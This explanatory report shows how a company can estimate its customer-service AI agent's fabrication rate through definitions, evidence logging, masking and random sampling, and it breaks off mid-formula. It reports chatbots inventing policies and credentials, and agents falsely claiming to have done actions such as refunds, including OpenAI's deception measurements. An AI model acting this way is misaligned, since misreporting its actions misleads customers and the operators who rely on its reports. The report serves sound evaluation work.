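# Measuring how often a customer-facing AI agent fabricates information

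## The problem and the numbers companies start with

A customer-facing AI agent is software that answers a company's customers in ordinary language and often also acts on their accounts, such as by changing an address or paying a refund. It runs on a language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Such models sometimes fabricate (the common word is "hallucinate"), which means that they state as fact something the evidence available to them does not support, or claim to have done something they did not do. A company that wants to know how often this happens often starts with two numbers. One is the share of conversations in which customers report an error. The other is the share in which a second language model, used to check the agent's answers, finds a fabrication. The two numbers can differ widely, and neither is the actual fabrication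 rate.

### How the agent works

From here on, this report uses an invented online retailer as its example. The retailer's agent has six parts. A language model writes the replies. A knowledge base holds the retailer's help pages and policies, and a search program finds the passages relevant to a customer's question. Tools are small programs the model can call to read or change account data, for example to look up an order or issue a refund. The retailer also writes rules, which are standing instructions to the model about what the agent may offer and when it must hand the customer over to a person. A log stores the conversation and, in a good set-up, whatever the search and the tools returned.

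Suppose a customer asks whether she can return boots she bought in a sale five weeks ago. The search program finds a passage on returns, and the model gets the purchase date from the order tool. The software combines the rules, the passage, the tool's result and the customer's question into one text, and the model continues that text with a reply, one word or part of a word at a time. Nothing in this process limits the reply to information in that text. If the passage doesn't mention sale items, the model may still invent a return period for them. The customer may also get a reply that her money is on its way when the refund tool has failed.

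In Germany, the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify, a company that sells cosmetic treatments, over false answers from its website chatbot, which also booked appointments. The association has published the judgment. In April 2025 a visitor asked the chatbot whether the company's two managing directors, both doctors, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said yes, and when asked two more questions, it gave them two more specialist titles that don't exist in Germany. Neither man had completed any specialist training. Aesthetify told the court that its contractor had trained the chatbot only on the company's own website texts and lists of common questions, which the chatbot kept in a searchable database. The association did not accept this account, but both sides agreed that the chatbot invented the qualifications even though the texts contained no false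 claim about the two doctors. After the complaint, Aesthetify added a rule that the model should answer neutrally whenever a question contained the German word for "specialist", and a filter that removed the word from replies.

### Why the model fabricates, and why it is hard to notice

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) traces the problem first to training, where a model learns what plausible writing looks like from text that isn't labelled true or false. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows regular patterns, but a particular person's birthday follows none, so even a model that predicts well can't work it out if the training text seldom mentions it. A retailer's return period for sale boots is much the same kind of fact. If the agent's search misses the passage that states it, the model has little to base an answer on except other shops' typical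 policies.

Most of the tests developers use to rank their models make the problem worse by rewarding guesses. They give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". OpenAI illustrated this with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older model scored slightly higher on accuracy but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. SimpleQA asks hard general-knowledge questions, and a support agent that has been given the right policy has an easier task, so these figures don't show how often a retailer's agent would fabricate information.

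The same training makes false replies hard to spot, because it gives them the grammar, tone and confidence of true ones. Customers rarely have the policy at hand to compare. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) points out that an invented policy looks real to both customers and courts when it comes through a company's own support channel. The judges in the Aesthetify case held that many consumers place particular trust in a computer's answer, because people generally regard machines as less prone to error than humans. The judges cited no survey, but if they are right, many customers will never question or report a false answer.

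### Two incidents

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for false information from its website's chatbot. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot about bereavement fares in November 2022. It replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, applied within the 90 days and got no refund. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada never explained what sort of chatbot it was, so the case does not show that a language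 model was at fault.

In April 2025, users of Cursor, a coding assistant from the start-up Anysphere, were logged out when they switched between devices. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reported that customers who asked why received an email from "Sam", which described the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy. eWeek quoted the email as presenting "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Sam was an AI bot, and the policy did not exist. The story spread from posts on Hacker News and Reddit, and some users reported cancelling their subscriptions. Anysphere's cofounder Michael Truell apologised and wrote that the company was investigating a bug that logged users out. The logouts were probably due to a fault in the product, and the invented policy had given customers a reason to stop asking about them.

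### Who answers for a false statement

By mid-2026, courts and regulators had mostly held companies responsible for what their own customer chatbots said, though the rulings were few and came from lower courts. In Germany, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify on 12 May 2026. The company had argued that its chatbot worked autonomously and that consumers know such systems make mistakes. The court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own commercial acts, mainly because Aesthetify controlled the chatbot, as its quick fix after the complaint proved. The court added that a careful business would have expected customers to ask about the doctors' qualifications and should have made sure before launch that the chatbot answered correctly. It allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and in June *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH*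 (2026), a case summary by the law firm CMS, listed the ruling as not final.

Britain's consumer regulator took a similar position in March 2026. According to the Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is as responsible for what its AI agent does as for what an employee does, even when another firm designed or supplied the agent. Breaches of consumer law can bring fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The regulator also expects someone with suitable experience to review the agent's answers and customers' complaints regularly, but it set no maximum error rate.

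American courts had not yet decided a similar case when the law firm DLA Piper published *The emerging common law of chatbots* in June 2026. By then California had passed AB 316, which bars defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm". DLA Piper read the Canadian and German decisions as a possible sign that courts will in effect hold companies strictly liable, meaning liable however careful they were. That goes beyond the Canadian decision, because the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care.

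The Hangzhou Internet Court in China ruled the other way in January 2026, dismissing a claim by a user named Liang, who had asked an AI application about a university. Sixth Tone reported that the application invented a campus, insisted that it existed and offered compensation if the information proved wrong. The court reasoned that an AI system cannot make legally binding promises by itself and that the developer had not authorised it to make any. The law firm Gowling WLG said the court applied a fault-based test and noted that the judgment is final. However, the case offers the retailer little reassurance, because the defendant ran a general-purpose application and was not a shop describing its own terms to its own customers.

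### Four rates

The retailer's agent holds 1,000,000 conversations a month. Customers report an error in 1,200 of them, a report rate of 0.12%. The retailer also runs a judge, a language model instructed to decide whether an agent's answer contains a fabrication. The judge flags 51,600 of the month's conversations, a flag rate of 5.16%, which is 43 times the report rate.

A third figure, the human-review rate, is the share of sampled conversations in which trained reviewers find a fabrication when they compare each answer with the evidence the agent had. The retailer has not measured this yet. All three figures are attempts to estimate the true rate, which is the share of conversations in which reviewers would find a fabrication if they carefully reviewed every one. Even at three minutes a conversation, that review would take 50,000 hours for a single month, so the retailer has to rely on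 estimates.

How far the flag rate can stray from the true rate depends on the judge's mistakes, and there are two ways for it to be wrong. It can flag a clean conversation, or it can pass one that contains a fabrication. A two-by-two table sets the judge's verdict against the truth:

| | Conversation contains a fabrication | Conversation is clean | Retailer's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) | 51,600 |
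| Judge passes it | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) | 948,400 |

The retailer knows the totals on the right and none of the four cells. Three measures describe how good the judge is:

- Sensitivity is TP / (TP + FN), the share of real fabrications that the judge flags.
- Specificity is TN / (TN + FP), the share of clean conversations that the judge correctly passes.
- Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of the judge's flags that are real fabrications.

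Precision depends on how often the agent fabricates as well as on the judge. If a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% reviews 10,000 conversations, of which 1,000 contain a fabrication, it flags 900 of those and 90 clean ones, so its precision is about 91%. If only 100 of the 10,000 contain a fabrication, the same judge flags 90 of those and 99 clean ones, and its precision falls to about 48%. The judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, but there are far fewer fabrications to find and slightly more clean conversations to flag by mistake.

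In the table's terms, the judge flags TP + FP conversations, while the true number of fabricating conversations is TP + FN. The flag rate therefore exceeds the true rate by (FP − FN) divided by the number of conversations, and the two rates are equal only when false alarms equal misses. The retailer's 51,600 flags are consistent with very different true rates. A judge with a specificity of 94.84% would produce that many flags even if the agent never fabricated. If every flag were correct but the judge caught only half of the fabrications, there would be 103,200 fabricating conversations, a true rate of 10.32%.

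The report rate has the same two weaknesses, since customers can overlook a fabrication or complain about a correct answer. The rate based on the retailer's 1,200 reports is closer to the true rate than the one based on its 51,600 flags only if the true rate is below 2.64%, the midpoint between the two. The retailer cannot tell from the counts alone whether it is, and nobody on its staff has read any of the conversations yet.

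## Deciding what counts as a fabrication, and per what

Before the retailer's staff read any conversations, they have to agree on what to count. For example, the agent might tell a customer that sale boots can be returned within 30 days and that the refund will take five working days. The 30-day limit is on the returns page, but nothing the agent retrieved mentions how long a refund takes, though five days happens to be right. One reviewer passes the reply because everything in it is true. Another marks it as a fabrication because the agent had no basis for the five days. A third counts two claims and marks only the one about the refund. All three read the reply correctly, but they would report error rates of 0%, 100% and 50% for it.

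### Unsupported or false

A statement is false if it doesn't match the facts. It is unsupported if nothing the agent had available backs it up. The two often go together, but either can occur without the other:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The returns page allows 30 days, and the agent says 30 | The page still shows 30 days after the retailer cut the period to 14, and the agent says 30 |
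| Unsupported | The agent says refunds take five working days, which is right but appears in nothing it retrieved | The agent invents a 60-day return period for sale boots |

The retailer counts everything in the bottom row as a fabrication, even statements that turn out to be true, for two reasons. First, support is easier to check than truth. A reviewer can check support by reading the evidence record, a stored copy of the documents, tool results, account data and rules as they stood when the agent answered. Checking truth may mean phoning the warehouse. Second, a lucky guess comes from the same process as an unlucky one. An agent that correctly guesses today that refunds take five working days will probably guess the same after the retailer changes its payment provider and refunds take ten.

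Human staff do badly on this test too. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) at the company T-Tech studied customer support for a referral programme. They used a language model to split 2,760 replies by human operators into 8,680 factual claims and look for each one in the knowledge base and the recorded customer data. These sources fully supported 74.8% of the claims. About half of the rest concerned customer records that were missing or incomplete, and most of the others concerned rules that nobody had written into the agent's documents. For example, one claim gave 96 hours as the time for a status update, and an editor later added that rule to the knowledge base.

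Manual review suggested that operators' own mistakes affected at most about 5% of the examples inspected, though the team did not measure this across all the replies. In a test on 100 examples, about a third of the checker's flags were wrong, so the real share of unsupported claims was probably below a quarter. Most of those claims seem to have been true.

The retailer can still use the support test to count its agent's unsupported statements, because the agent lacks the records and experience that the operators had. When an operator says something that isn't in the knowledge base, the most likely explanation is a gap in the knowledge base, whereas an agent that does so is guessing. But the retailer can't fairly compare the agent with its human staff unless it checks the staff's statements against everything *they* could see.

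When the agent correctly repeats an outdated help page, the customer is just as misled as by a fabrication, and the retailer may be just as liable, but the page needs fixing rather than the agent. Reviewers should log such cases as source errors and report their rate separately.

### Kinds of fabrication

An agent with tools can get more things wrong than a chatbot that only answers questions from documents. For the retailer, five kinds cover most cases:

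| Kind | Example | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Invented policy | Sale boots can come back within 60 days | Retrieved passages and rules |
| Wrong account detail | The order went to an address that isn't on the account | Account data |
| Misreported tool result | The parcel is out for delivery, though the tracking tool returned "label created" | The tool's output |
| Action claimed but not done | The refund is on its way, though the refund tool returned an error | The log of tool calls |
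| Phantom item | A can of waterproofing spray is in the cart, though nobody put it there | The cart's contents at that moment |

If the agent claims that it just added the spray itself, reviewers file the case under claimed actions, because the log of tool calls shows whether it did.

Ordinary fact-checking can miss the last three kinds, since no public source shows whether a refund went through. OpenAI measures this sort of failure separately from factual errors and calls it deception, which it defines as an answer that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI gave its models questions that required web browsing, then disabled the browsing tool or made it return errors. Its older model o3 gave deceptive answers 61% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 11%. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a much lower rate in ordinary use,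 where the later GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of production traffic. That figure includes overconfident answers as well as false reports of what tools returned and false claims to be working in the background, so it isn't a rate of false action claims alone.

Rule violations and omissions are similar to fabrication but are separate faults. An agent breaks a rule when it reveals or offers something it shouldn't, even if what it says is true. In an example from Stoianov and colleagues, a tool shows the agent the bonus due to a customer who invited a friend. If the agent tells the friend that amount, the statement is fully supported but violates the disclosure rules. An omission leaves out something the customer needed to know, such as that returned boots must be unworn.

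The retailer should count both, but separately from fabrications, because the repairs differ. The T-Tech team combined them all into one "hallucination rate", and its judge flagged 8.6% of the final agent's text answers. It flagged 6.3% of answers for breaking a response rule (which included leaving out required information), 8.0% for distorting the evidence, and 0.8% for using outside knowledge. One answer could carry several flags, so the published figures don't show how many of the 8.6% only broke a rule. A manager who saw only the total might spend months improving the search program when the rules needed rewriting.

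Some omissions belong in the fabrication rate. Suppose the policy on the returns page covers only unworn boots. If the agent leaves out that condition and tells a customer who has worn her boots that she can return them, it has claimed more than its source supports. Reviewers should ask whether the evidence supports the sentence as that customer would understand it.

### Severity

A single fabrication rate counts a wrong launch year for a boot the same as an invented refund, so it doesn't show how serious the errors are. *LLM Hallucinations in Conversational AI for Customer Service* (2025), by researchers at the Norwegian institute SINTEF and the chatbot vendor boost.ai, adapts existing classifications of language-model errors to customer service and reports a survey of 274 potential end-users. Every type of error could damage trust, but respondents objected most to wrong information and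 to errors that might have bad consequences for them.

The vendor's summary, boost.ai's *Orchestrating trust* (2026), adds that respondents rated factual errors as worse than misunderstood requests, self-contradictions or omissions. They were especially worried about errors involving their own money, and more forgiving of errors that were immediately obvious, provided they could still get the problem solved. The company sells a product meant to prevent such errors, but its account agrees with the study's abstract. It also points out that the ranking has a weakness, because people can forgive an omission only if they notice it. The survey is therefore a better guide to what annoys customers than to what harms them.

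A severity scale should therefore start from what could happen if the customer believed the statement and it proved wrong:

| Level | Possible consequence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trivial | The customer would do nothing differently | The agent gives an invented launch year for a boot |
| 2. Minor | The customer loses time or has to get in touch again | The agent promises delivery on Thursday without tracking data |
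| 3. Major | The customer loses money or a right, or makes a choice that is hard to undo | The agent invents a 60-day return period |
| 4. Critical | Someone gets hurt, loses a large sum or loses control of an account | The agent tells a customer with a latex allergy, without evidence, that an insole is latex-free |

Reviewers rate the possible consequence because they rarely know what the customer did next. They also need a monetary cut-off for "large", which the retailer has to set before the review starts. T-Tech's own reviews show how much the cut-off matters. Experts found some error in 9.3% of the agent's conversations, but a critical error in only 0.7% of a separate sample.

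### Claim, answer or conversation

The retailer can count fabrications per claim, per answer or per conversation. A claim is the smallest statement that can be right or wrong by itself. An answer is one message from the agent, and a conversation runs from the customer's first message to the last reply.

Suppose 0.5% of the agent's claims are fabrications and each conversation contains six claims. If fabrications strike claims independently, meaning that one doesn't make another more or less likely, the chance that all six are clean is 0.995^6, or about 97.04%. The share of conversations with at least one fabrication is then

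1 − 0.995^6 ≈ 2.96%.

The same agent thus has a fabrication rate of 0.5% per claim or about 3% per conversation. Conversely, the judge's flag rate of 5.16% of conversations would correspond to about 0.88% of claims.

In practice fabrications cluster. An agent that has invented a 60-day return period may go on to work out a deadline from it and tell the customer there is no hurry. A simple identity takes care of this, whatever the pattern:

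share of conversations affected = (claims per conversation × share of claims fabricated) ÷ average number of fabrications in an affected conversation.

If an agent handles 1,000,000 conversations a month with six claims each, a fabrication rate of 0.5% per claim means 30,000 fabricated claims. These affect 3% of conversations if no two fall in the same one, 1.5% if they come in pairs, and 0.5% if they come six at a time. Assuming that fabrications are independent gives a figure close to the 3% upper limit, so a company that converts its claim rate this way will usually overstate its conversation rate.

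In T-Tech's figures on human operators, the checker found that 24.1% of 9,210 claims and questions lacked full support, and that 45.2% of replies contained at least one of these. Replies averaged about 3.3 claims and questions. If every reply had that many and they failed independently, about 60% of replies would have contained at least one failure. The actual share was lower partly because failures clustered and partly because some replies were much longer than others.

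Each unit can also mislead over time. If conversations grow from six claims to nine, the conversation rate in the independent case rises from about 3% to 4.4%, even though the agent is just as reliable per claim. If the agent starts adding six safe sentences from the help pages to every conversation, its claim rate halves, but customers receive as many fabrications as before.

The retailer's main figure should be the share of conversations that contain a fabrication, since customer reports and judge flags are already counted per conversation. The retailer should publish the average number of claims per conversation next to that figure, and keep claim-level counts for the engineers who find the faults.

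### The two units in OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has published figures in both units for its models' answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT use. A language model with web access graded the answers. The first two rows of the table come from OpenAI's August 2025 card. The other three rows give the values that the news site Aigazine reported from the December 2025 card, which presented its results as charts.

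| Card | Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| August 2025 | gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

These models are old by now, but their figures show why the choice of unit matters. In August, gpt-5-thinking's responses contained 7.2 correct claims on average, which implies about 7.5 claims in all. Of these claims, 4.5% were wrong. If errors were independent, about 29% of responses would have contained at least one, but OpenAI reported 4.8%. Its claim rate included minor errors, while its response rate counted only major ones. The errors probably also clustered in a small share of responses. The published numbers don't show how much each factor contributed.

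GPT-5 Thinking appears in both cards, and between August and December its claim rate fell by three-quarters while its response rate rose by half. OpenAI tests the latest version of each older model, so the model may have changed a little, but a small change is unlikely to move the two rates so far in opposite directions. OpenAI probably changed the prompts, the grader or the way the grader split responses into claims. In either case, the fall from 4.5% to 0.8% is not good evidence of progress between two models.

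OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives a slightly different response-level figure, with at least one error in 6.1% of answers when the model could search the web and in 12% when it could not. OpenAI also notes that claim-level rates are far lower because most responses contain many claims.

The baseline tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) no longer included either rate. In May 2026, the company said that moving from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant had cut the number of hallucinated claims on medical, legal and financial prompts by 52.5%, according to Peters in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*. Because this is a relative reduction, it could mean a fall from 10% to 4.75% or from 1% to 0.475%.

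None of these figures would work as a target for the retailer, because OpenAI's grader looked for statements that were false according to the web, while the retailer's reviewers look for statements that the evidence record doesn't support.

### A definition for reviewers

The retailer's reviewers work from the following page.

A fabrication is a statement of fact by the agent that nothing in the evidence record supports. This includes any claim that the agent took an action it did not take.

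1. Split each message from the agent into claims. Include facts that a question takes for granted: "Which of your two orders is late?" claims that there are two orders. Skip greetings, sympathy and opinions. Count a repeated claim once.
2. Look for support in the evidence record only. Do not rely on your own knowledge of the retailer's policies, and do not search the web.
3. Accept a claim if the record states it or if it follows by simple arithmetic or plain inference. The customer's own words are evidence of what the customer wants or reports, and of nothing else.
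4. Accept general knowledge, such as the date of Christmas, but never about the retailer, its products, its delivery firms or the customer's account.
5. Mark a claim that goes further than its source, for example by dropping a condition that could change the answer for this customer.
6. Mark an unsupported claim even if the agent softened it with "probably" or "should". An admission that the agent doesn't know is not a claim.
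7. For an action the agent claims to have completed, find the successful tool call that came before the message. For a promise, find the rule or tool result behind it.
8. If part of the record is missing and could settle the matter, mark the claim "cannot decide".
9. Give every fabrication one kind and one severity level. If you hesitate between two levels, choose the higher.
10. Log source errors, broken rules and omissions separately. They do not make a conversation a fabricating one unless point 5 applies.
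11. Count the conversation as fabricating if it contains at least one fabrication of any level. Record its highest level, so that the retailer can also report the share at level 3 or above.

Under these rules, the reply about the sale boots contains two claims. The claim about 30 days passes, but the claim about five working days is a level 2 fabrication, an invented policy, even though it is correct.

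## Keeping the right records and drawing the sample

Reviewers can apply that definition only if the retailer has saved the information the agent had when it answered. The retailer can't reconstruct most of it later, because help pages change, parcels move and customers empty their carts.

### What to log

| What to save | What reviewers use it for |
|---|---|
| Every message in the conversation, with its time | Seeing what the agent claimed, and in what order |
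| Every tool call, including failed ones, with its inputs, unedited result and time | Checking reported results and claimed actions |
| The text of each passage the search returned, with the page's version number | Checking statements about policies and products |
| The account data and the cart as they stood at that moment | Checking account details and catching phantom items |
| The rules in force | Checking promises and offers |
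| The versions of the model and of the prompt (the template from which the software assembles the model's input) | Tracing a change in the rate to an update |

Standard logging software leaves out most of this by default. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a common format for logging AI systems, makes messages, rules, tool results and retrieved documents optional because they are bulky and often contain personal data. With the default settings, the retailer would know that the agent called the tracking tool but not that the tool returned "label created". Even a company that opts in to logging documents may get only an identifier and a relevance score for each, the minimum the format requires. If the page has since changed, the identifier leads to the new text. For live systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately,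 under its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the log.

Suppose that on 10 May the returns page allows 30 days for sale boots, and the agent tells a customer this. On 1 June the retailer cuts the period to 14 days and updates the page. A week later a reviewer checks the May answer against the page and marks it as a fabrication, although it was correct and supported by the page at the time. The same reviewer would pass a May answer in which the agent had invented a 14-day limit. If the agent correctly quoted the 30 days in 40,000 of May's million conversations, checking them against the June page could add up to four percentage points to the fabrication rate.

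The search program may have returned an old copy of a document, so looking up which version was current that day isn't always enough to establish what the agent read. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that a customer's question matches the "30 days" and "60 days" versions of a policy almost equally well, so a search that ignores dates may return either one. Reviewers can tell that the agent repeated an outdated version, and record a source error, only if the log contains the passage the search returned.

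Account data also needs to be saved as it stood at the time of the chat. Stoianov and colleagues exported each customer's records in that state, so that when they later re-ran the agent on old conversations, its tools returned the data they would have returned during the original chat. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes an auditing system that saves the complete input before every model call. It also records both the model name requested and the one the provider reports, since the same name may not always refer to the same model.

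The log should keep a tool's output apart from the agent's account of it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if both go into one general message field, later readers may mistake the agent's account for the tool's output, which would hide the misreported results reviewers are looking for. The log should also distinguish evidence the retailer withheld on purpose from evidence it never captured, because only the second is a fault in the logging.

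A retailer will usually have to choose how long to keep these records, because the law rarely sets a period. The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires automatic logs only for high-risk systems, starting in December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type, and a shop's support agent will not normally count as high-risk. Companies using high-risk systems must keep the logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* summary. If the retailer can't afford to store every record in full, it should randomly select which conversations to store as each one starts, before anyone knows how it will go.

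### Masking personal data

Conversations contain names, addresses and order numbers, and a company may want to mask these before reviewers or an outside model see them. But masking can remove the details a reviewer has to check. For example, if the account lists 12 Mill Lane and the agent says 21 Mill Lane, replacing both with "[ADDRESS]" hides the error.

*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) compared five models' scores on the same test questions with and without masking. On a test of answering questions from retrieved documents, masking lowered GPT-4o mini's score from 0.80 to 0.32. On a reasoning test, the same model scored 0.70 when each name had its own numbered tag, 0.58 with general labels such as "[CITY]", and 0.52 with blanks. Numbered tags don't help with amounts. When the exchange rates $1.36 and $1.40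 were masked, the model answered that the euro had fallen when it had risen. The models in the study are old, but even a better model or a person couldn't recover the masked amounts.

Masking software also makes mistakes. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) checked 1,000 tutoring sessions that a company had masked with Microsoft's Presidio, a widely used tool. About 65% of the 4,648 masked messages contained something that Presidio had wrongly removed. In one case, it had apparently mistaken the decimal places of a division for a driving licence number. It also missed real names in 159 messages. In the researchers' invented illustrations of these failures, Presidio caught "hey Olivia" but not "hey olivia". Maths lessons are an extreme case, but support conversations are also full of prices, dates and order numbers.

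The retailer should mask the conversation and its evidence record together, replacing each name or address with the same substitute wherever it appears. It should leave prices, quantities and time limits unchanged, and shift all dates in a conversation by the same number of days so the intervals between them stay the same. Stoianov and colleagues used such consistent, invented substitutes before sending data to outside models. Staff authorised to see customer data can review the originals.

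### Why the sample has to be random

A sample can be used to estimate the fabrication rate only if conversations are picked at random and each has a known, nonzero chance of being picked. In the simplest design, all million conversations have the same chance. The retailer lists every conversation from the month, including those that customers abandoned or that ended with a human colleague, and a program picks 1,000 at random.

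Reviewers must not replace a sampled conversation because it is long, dull or incomplete. If 50 of the 1,000 sampled conversations have no usable evidence record and reviewers find fabrications in 30 of the other 950, the share in the full sample could be anywhere from 3% (if none of the 50 contain fabrications) to 8% (if all of them do). Dropping the 50 hides that uncertainty, and a tool may well have failed in the same conversations where the logging failed.

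The list from which the sample is drawn can also be wrong for the purpose. T-Tech's judge had an 8.6% flag rate on 500 conversations, drawn at random from those that the team's older bot had passed to a human, which were probably harder than average. In a random sample of 800 live conversations, human assessors found unsupported claims in only 0.6% of the same agent's answers. Part of the gap comes from the judge's broader definition, which included broken rules, but 8.6% would still be a poor estimate for ordinary traffic.

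Reviewing only complaints is a more obvious mistake, because it misses fabrications that customers don't report. Suppose the retailer's staff read all 1,200 conversations that customers reported and confirm a fabrication in 840. This means 70% of the complaints were justified. Dividing 840 by the full million conversations gives 0.084%, but this is only a lower limit on the fabrication rate, since nobody has read the other 998,800. Reviewing only escalations, the conversations that the agent hands to a person, has the same problem, because a customer who believes an invented policy has no reason to ask for a person.

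Low ratings are not much better. In T-Tech's live trial, the response rate for ratings was 8.8% with the new agent. Customers gave it an average of 4.38 and the older scripted bot 4.45, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet experts found errors in 9.3% of the agent's conversations and 25.9% of the bot's, an improvement the ratings didn't reflect. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from Pinterest, where the measured share of views going to forbidden content correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

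Complaints and escalations are still good places to look for faults to fix, but the retailer has to leave the cases it finds this way out of the fabrication rate or weight them correctly.

### Sampling by group

Stratified sampling supplies that weight. The retailer divides the month's conversations into groups, draws a random sample from each, and combines the results according to the groups' real sizes:

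estimated rate = Σ (N_h / N) × (x_h / n_h)

N is the number of conversations in the month, and N_h is the number in group h. Reviewers read n_h conversations from group h and find fabrications in x_h of them.

Conversations with complaints can be one of the groups. If reviewers also read 1,000 random conversations from the 998,800 without a complaint and find fabrications in 29, the estimate is 0.12% × 70% + 99.88% × 2.9%, or about 2.98%. The complaints contribute less than a tenth of a percentage point because they make up only 0.12% of conversations.

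Dividing by topic or language is useful when the retailer suspects that the agent is weaker in some areas and wants enough conversations from each:

| Topic | Conversations in the month | Reviewed | With a fabrication | Rate | Conversations each review stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders and delivery | 600,000 | 400 | 4 | 1% | 1,500 |
| Returns and refunds | 300,000 | 300 | 15 | 5% | 1,000 |
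| Product questions | 100,000 | 300 | 27 | 9% | 333 |

The weighted estimate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.1 × 9% = 3.0%. Simply adding up the columns would give 46 out of 1,000, or 4.6%, which is higher because product questions make up 30% of the reviews but only 10% of the traffic.

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) includes a proof that the weighted estimate is correct on average no matter how the tester forms the groups and divides the reviews among them, as long as each group gets at least one random pick. A bad division therefore doesn't bias the estimate, but it does make it less precise. The retailer can also use the judge's flags to form groups.

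Pinterest takes this further by giving every post its own chance of selection. Dobi and colleagues make that chance proportional to the post's views multiplied by a risk score from another model, then divide each sampled post's result by its chance to correct for the unequal selection. A small minimum ensures that even a post with a score of zero can be selected, since no weighting could make up for its absence. A review of complaints alone fails for this reason, because 998,800 conversations have no chance of selection.

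### How many conversations to review

Suppose reviewers read 1,000 conversations from a simple random sample and find a fabrication in 30. The estimate is 3%, but another 1,000 might have produced 24 or 37. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual measure of this variation, the standard error:

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000) ≈ 0.54 percentage points.

Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.9% to 4.1%. An interval built this way should contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 samples. The formula assumes that the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low by a given amount, which is a poor approximation when errors are rare. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it for samples smaller than a few hundred. The Wilson interval copes better:

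(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 30 out of 1,000, the confidence interval runs from 2.1% to 4.3%, or 21,000 to 43,000 conversations a month. The interval is wide, but it excludes both the 0.12% report rate and the 5.16% flag rate.

To get an interval of plus or minus half a point, the retailer needs

n = 1.96² × 0.03 × 0.97 / 0.005² ≈ 4,500 conversations,

which takes 225 hours at three minutes each. Halving the margin again would take four times as many. The month's total hardly matters, and a shop with only 50,000 conversations would need nearly as large a sample.

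Grouping by topic doesn't save much work in estimating the overall rate. The standard error in the topic example is 0.51 points, and the best division of the 1,000 reviews would lower it only to 0.49. Grouping helps more with the rates for individual topics. With 300 reviews, the 9% rate for product questions has an interval of 6.3% to 12.8%. A simple random sample of 1,000 would include only about 100 of these conversations, and the same 9% rate would then have an interval of 4.8% to 16.2%.

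The most serious fabrications are also the rarest, so even a large sample gives only an imprecise estimate of their rate. T-Tech's critical-error rate of 0.7% comes from about five cases in 722 conversation segments. Its interval was 0.3% to 1.6%, so the true rate could be more than twice the estimate.

If reviewers find no fabrications, the estimated standard error is zero, which wrongly implies certainty. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), written for surgeons who reported operations without complications, recommends the rule of three: if an event doesn't occur in n cases, its rate could still be as high as about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n.

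Finding no critical fabrications in 300 conversations is therefore compatible with a rate of 1%, or 10,000 conversations a month. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, or 100 conversations a month, reviewers would have to read 30,000 randomly chosen conversations without finding any. That much reading isn't realistic, so the retailer also needs targeted searches for critical errors, even though these don't show how often the errors occur.

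### Several answers from one conversation

These formulas assume that each reviewed item is independent of the others, but fabrications tend to cluster in the same conversations. If the retailer wants a rate per answer and reviews five answers in each of 200 conversations, it will therefore get less information than it would from 1,000 independent answers.

The design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for surveys, measures the loss:

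design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

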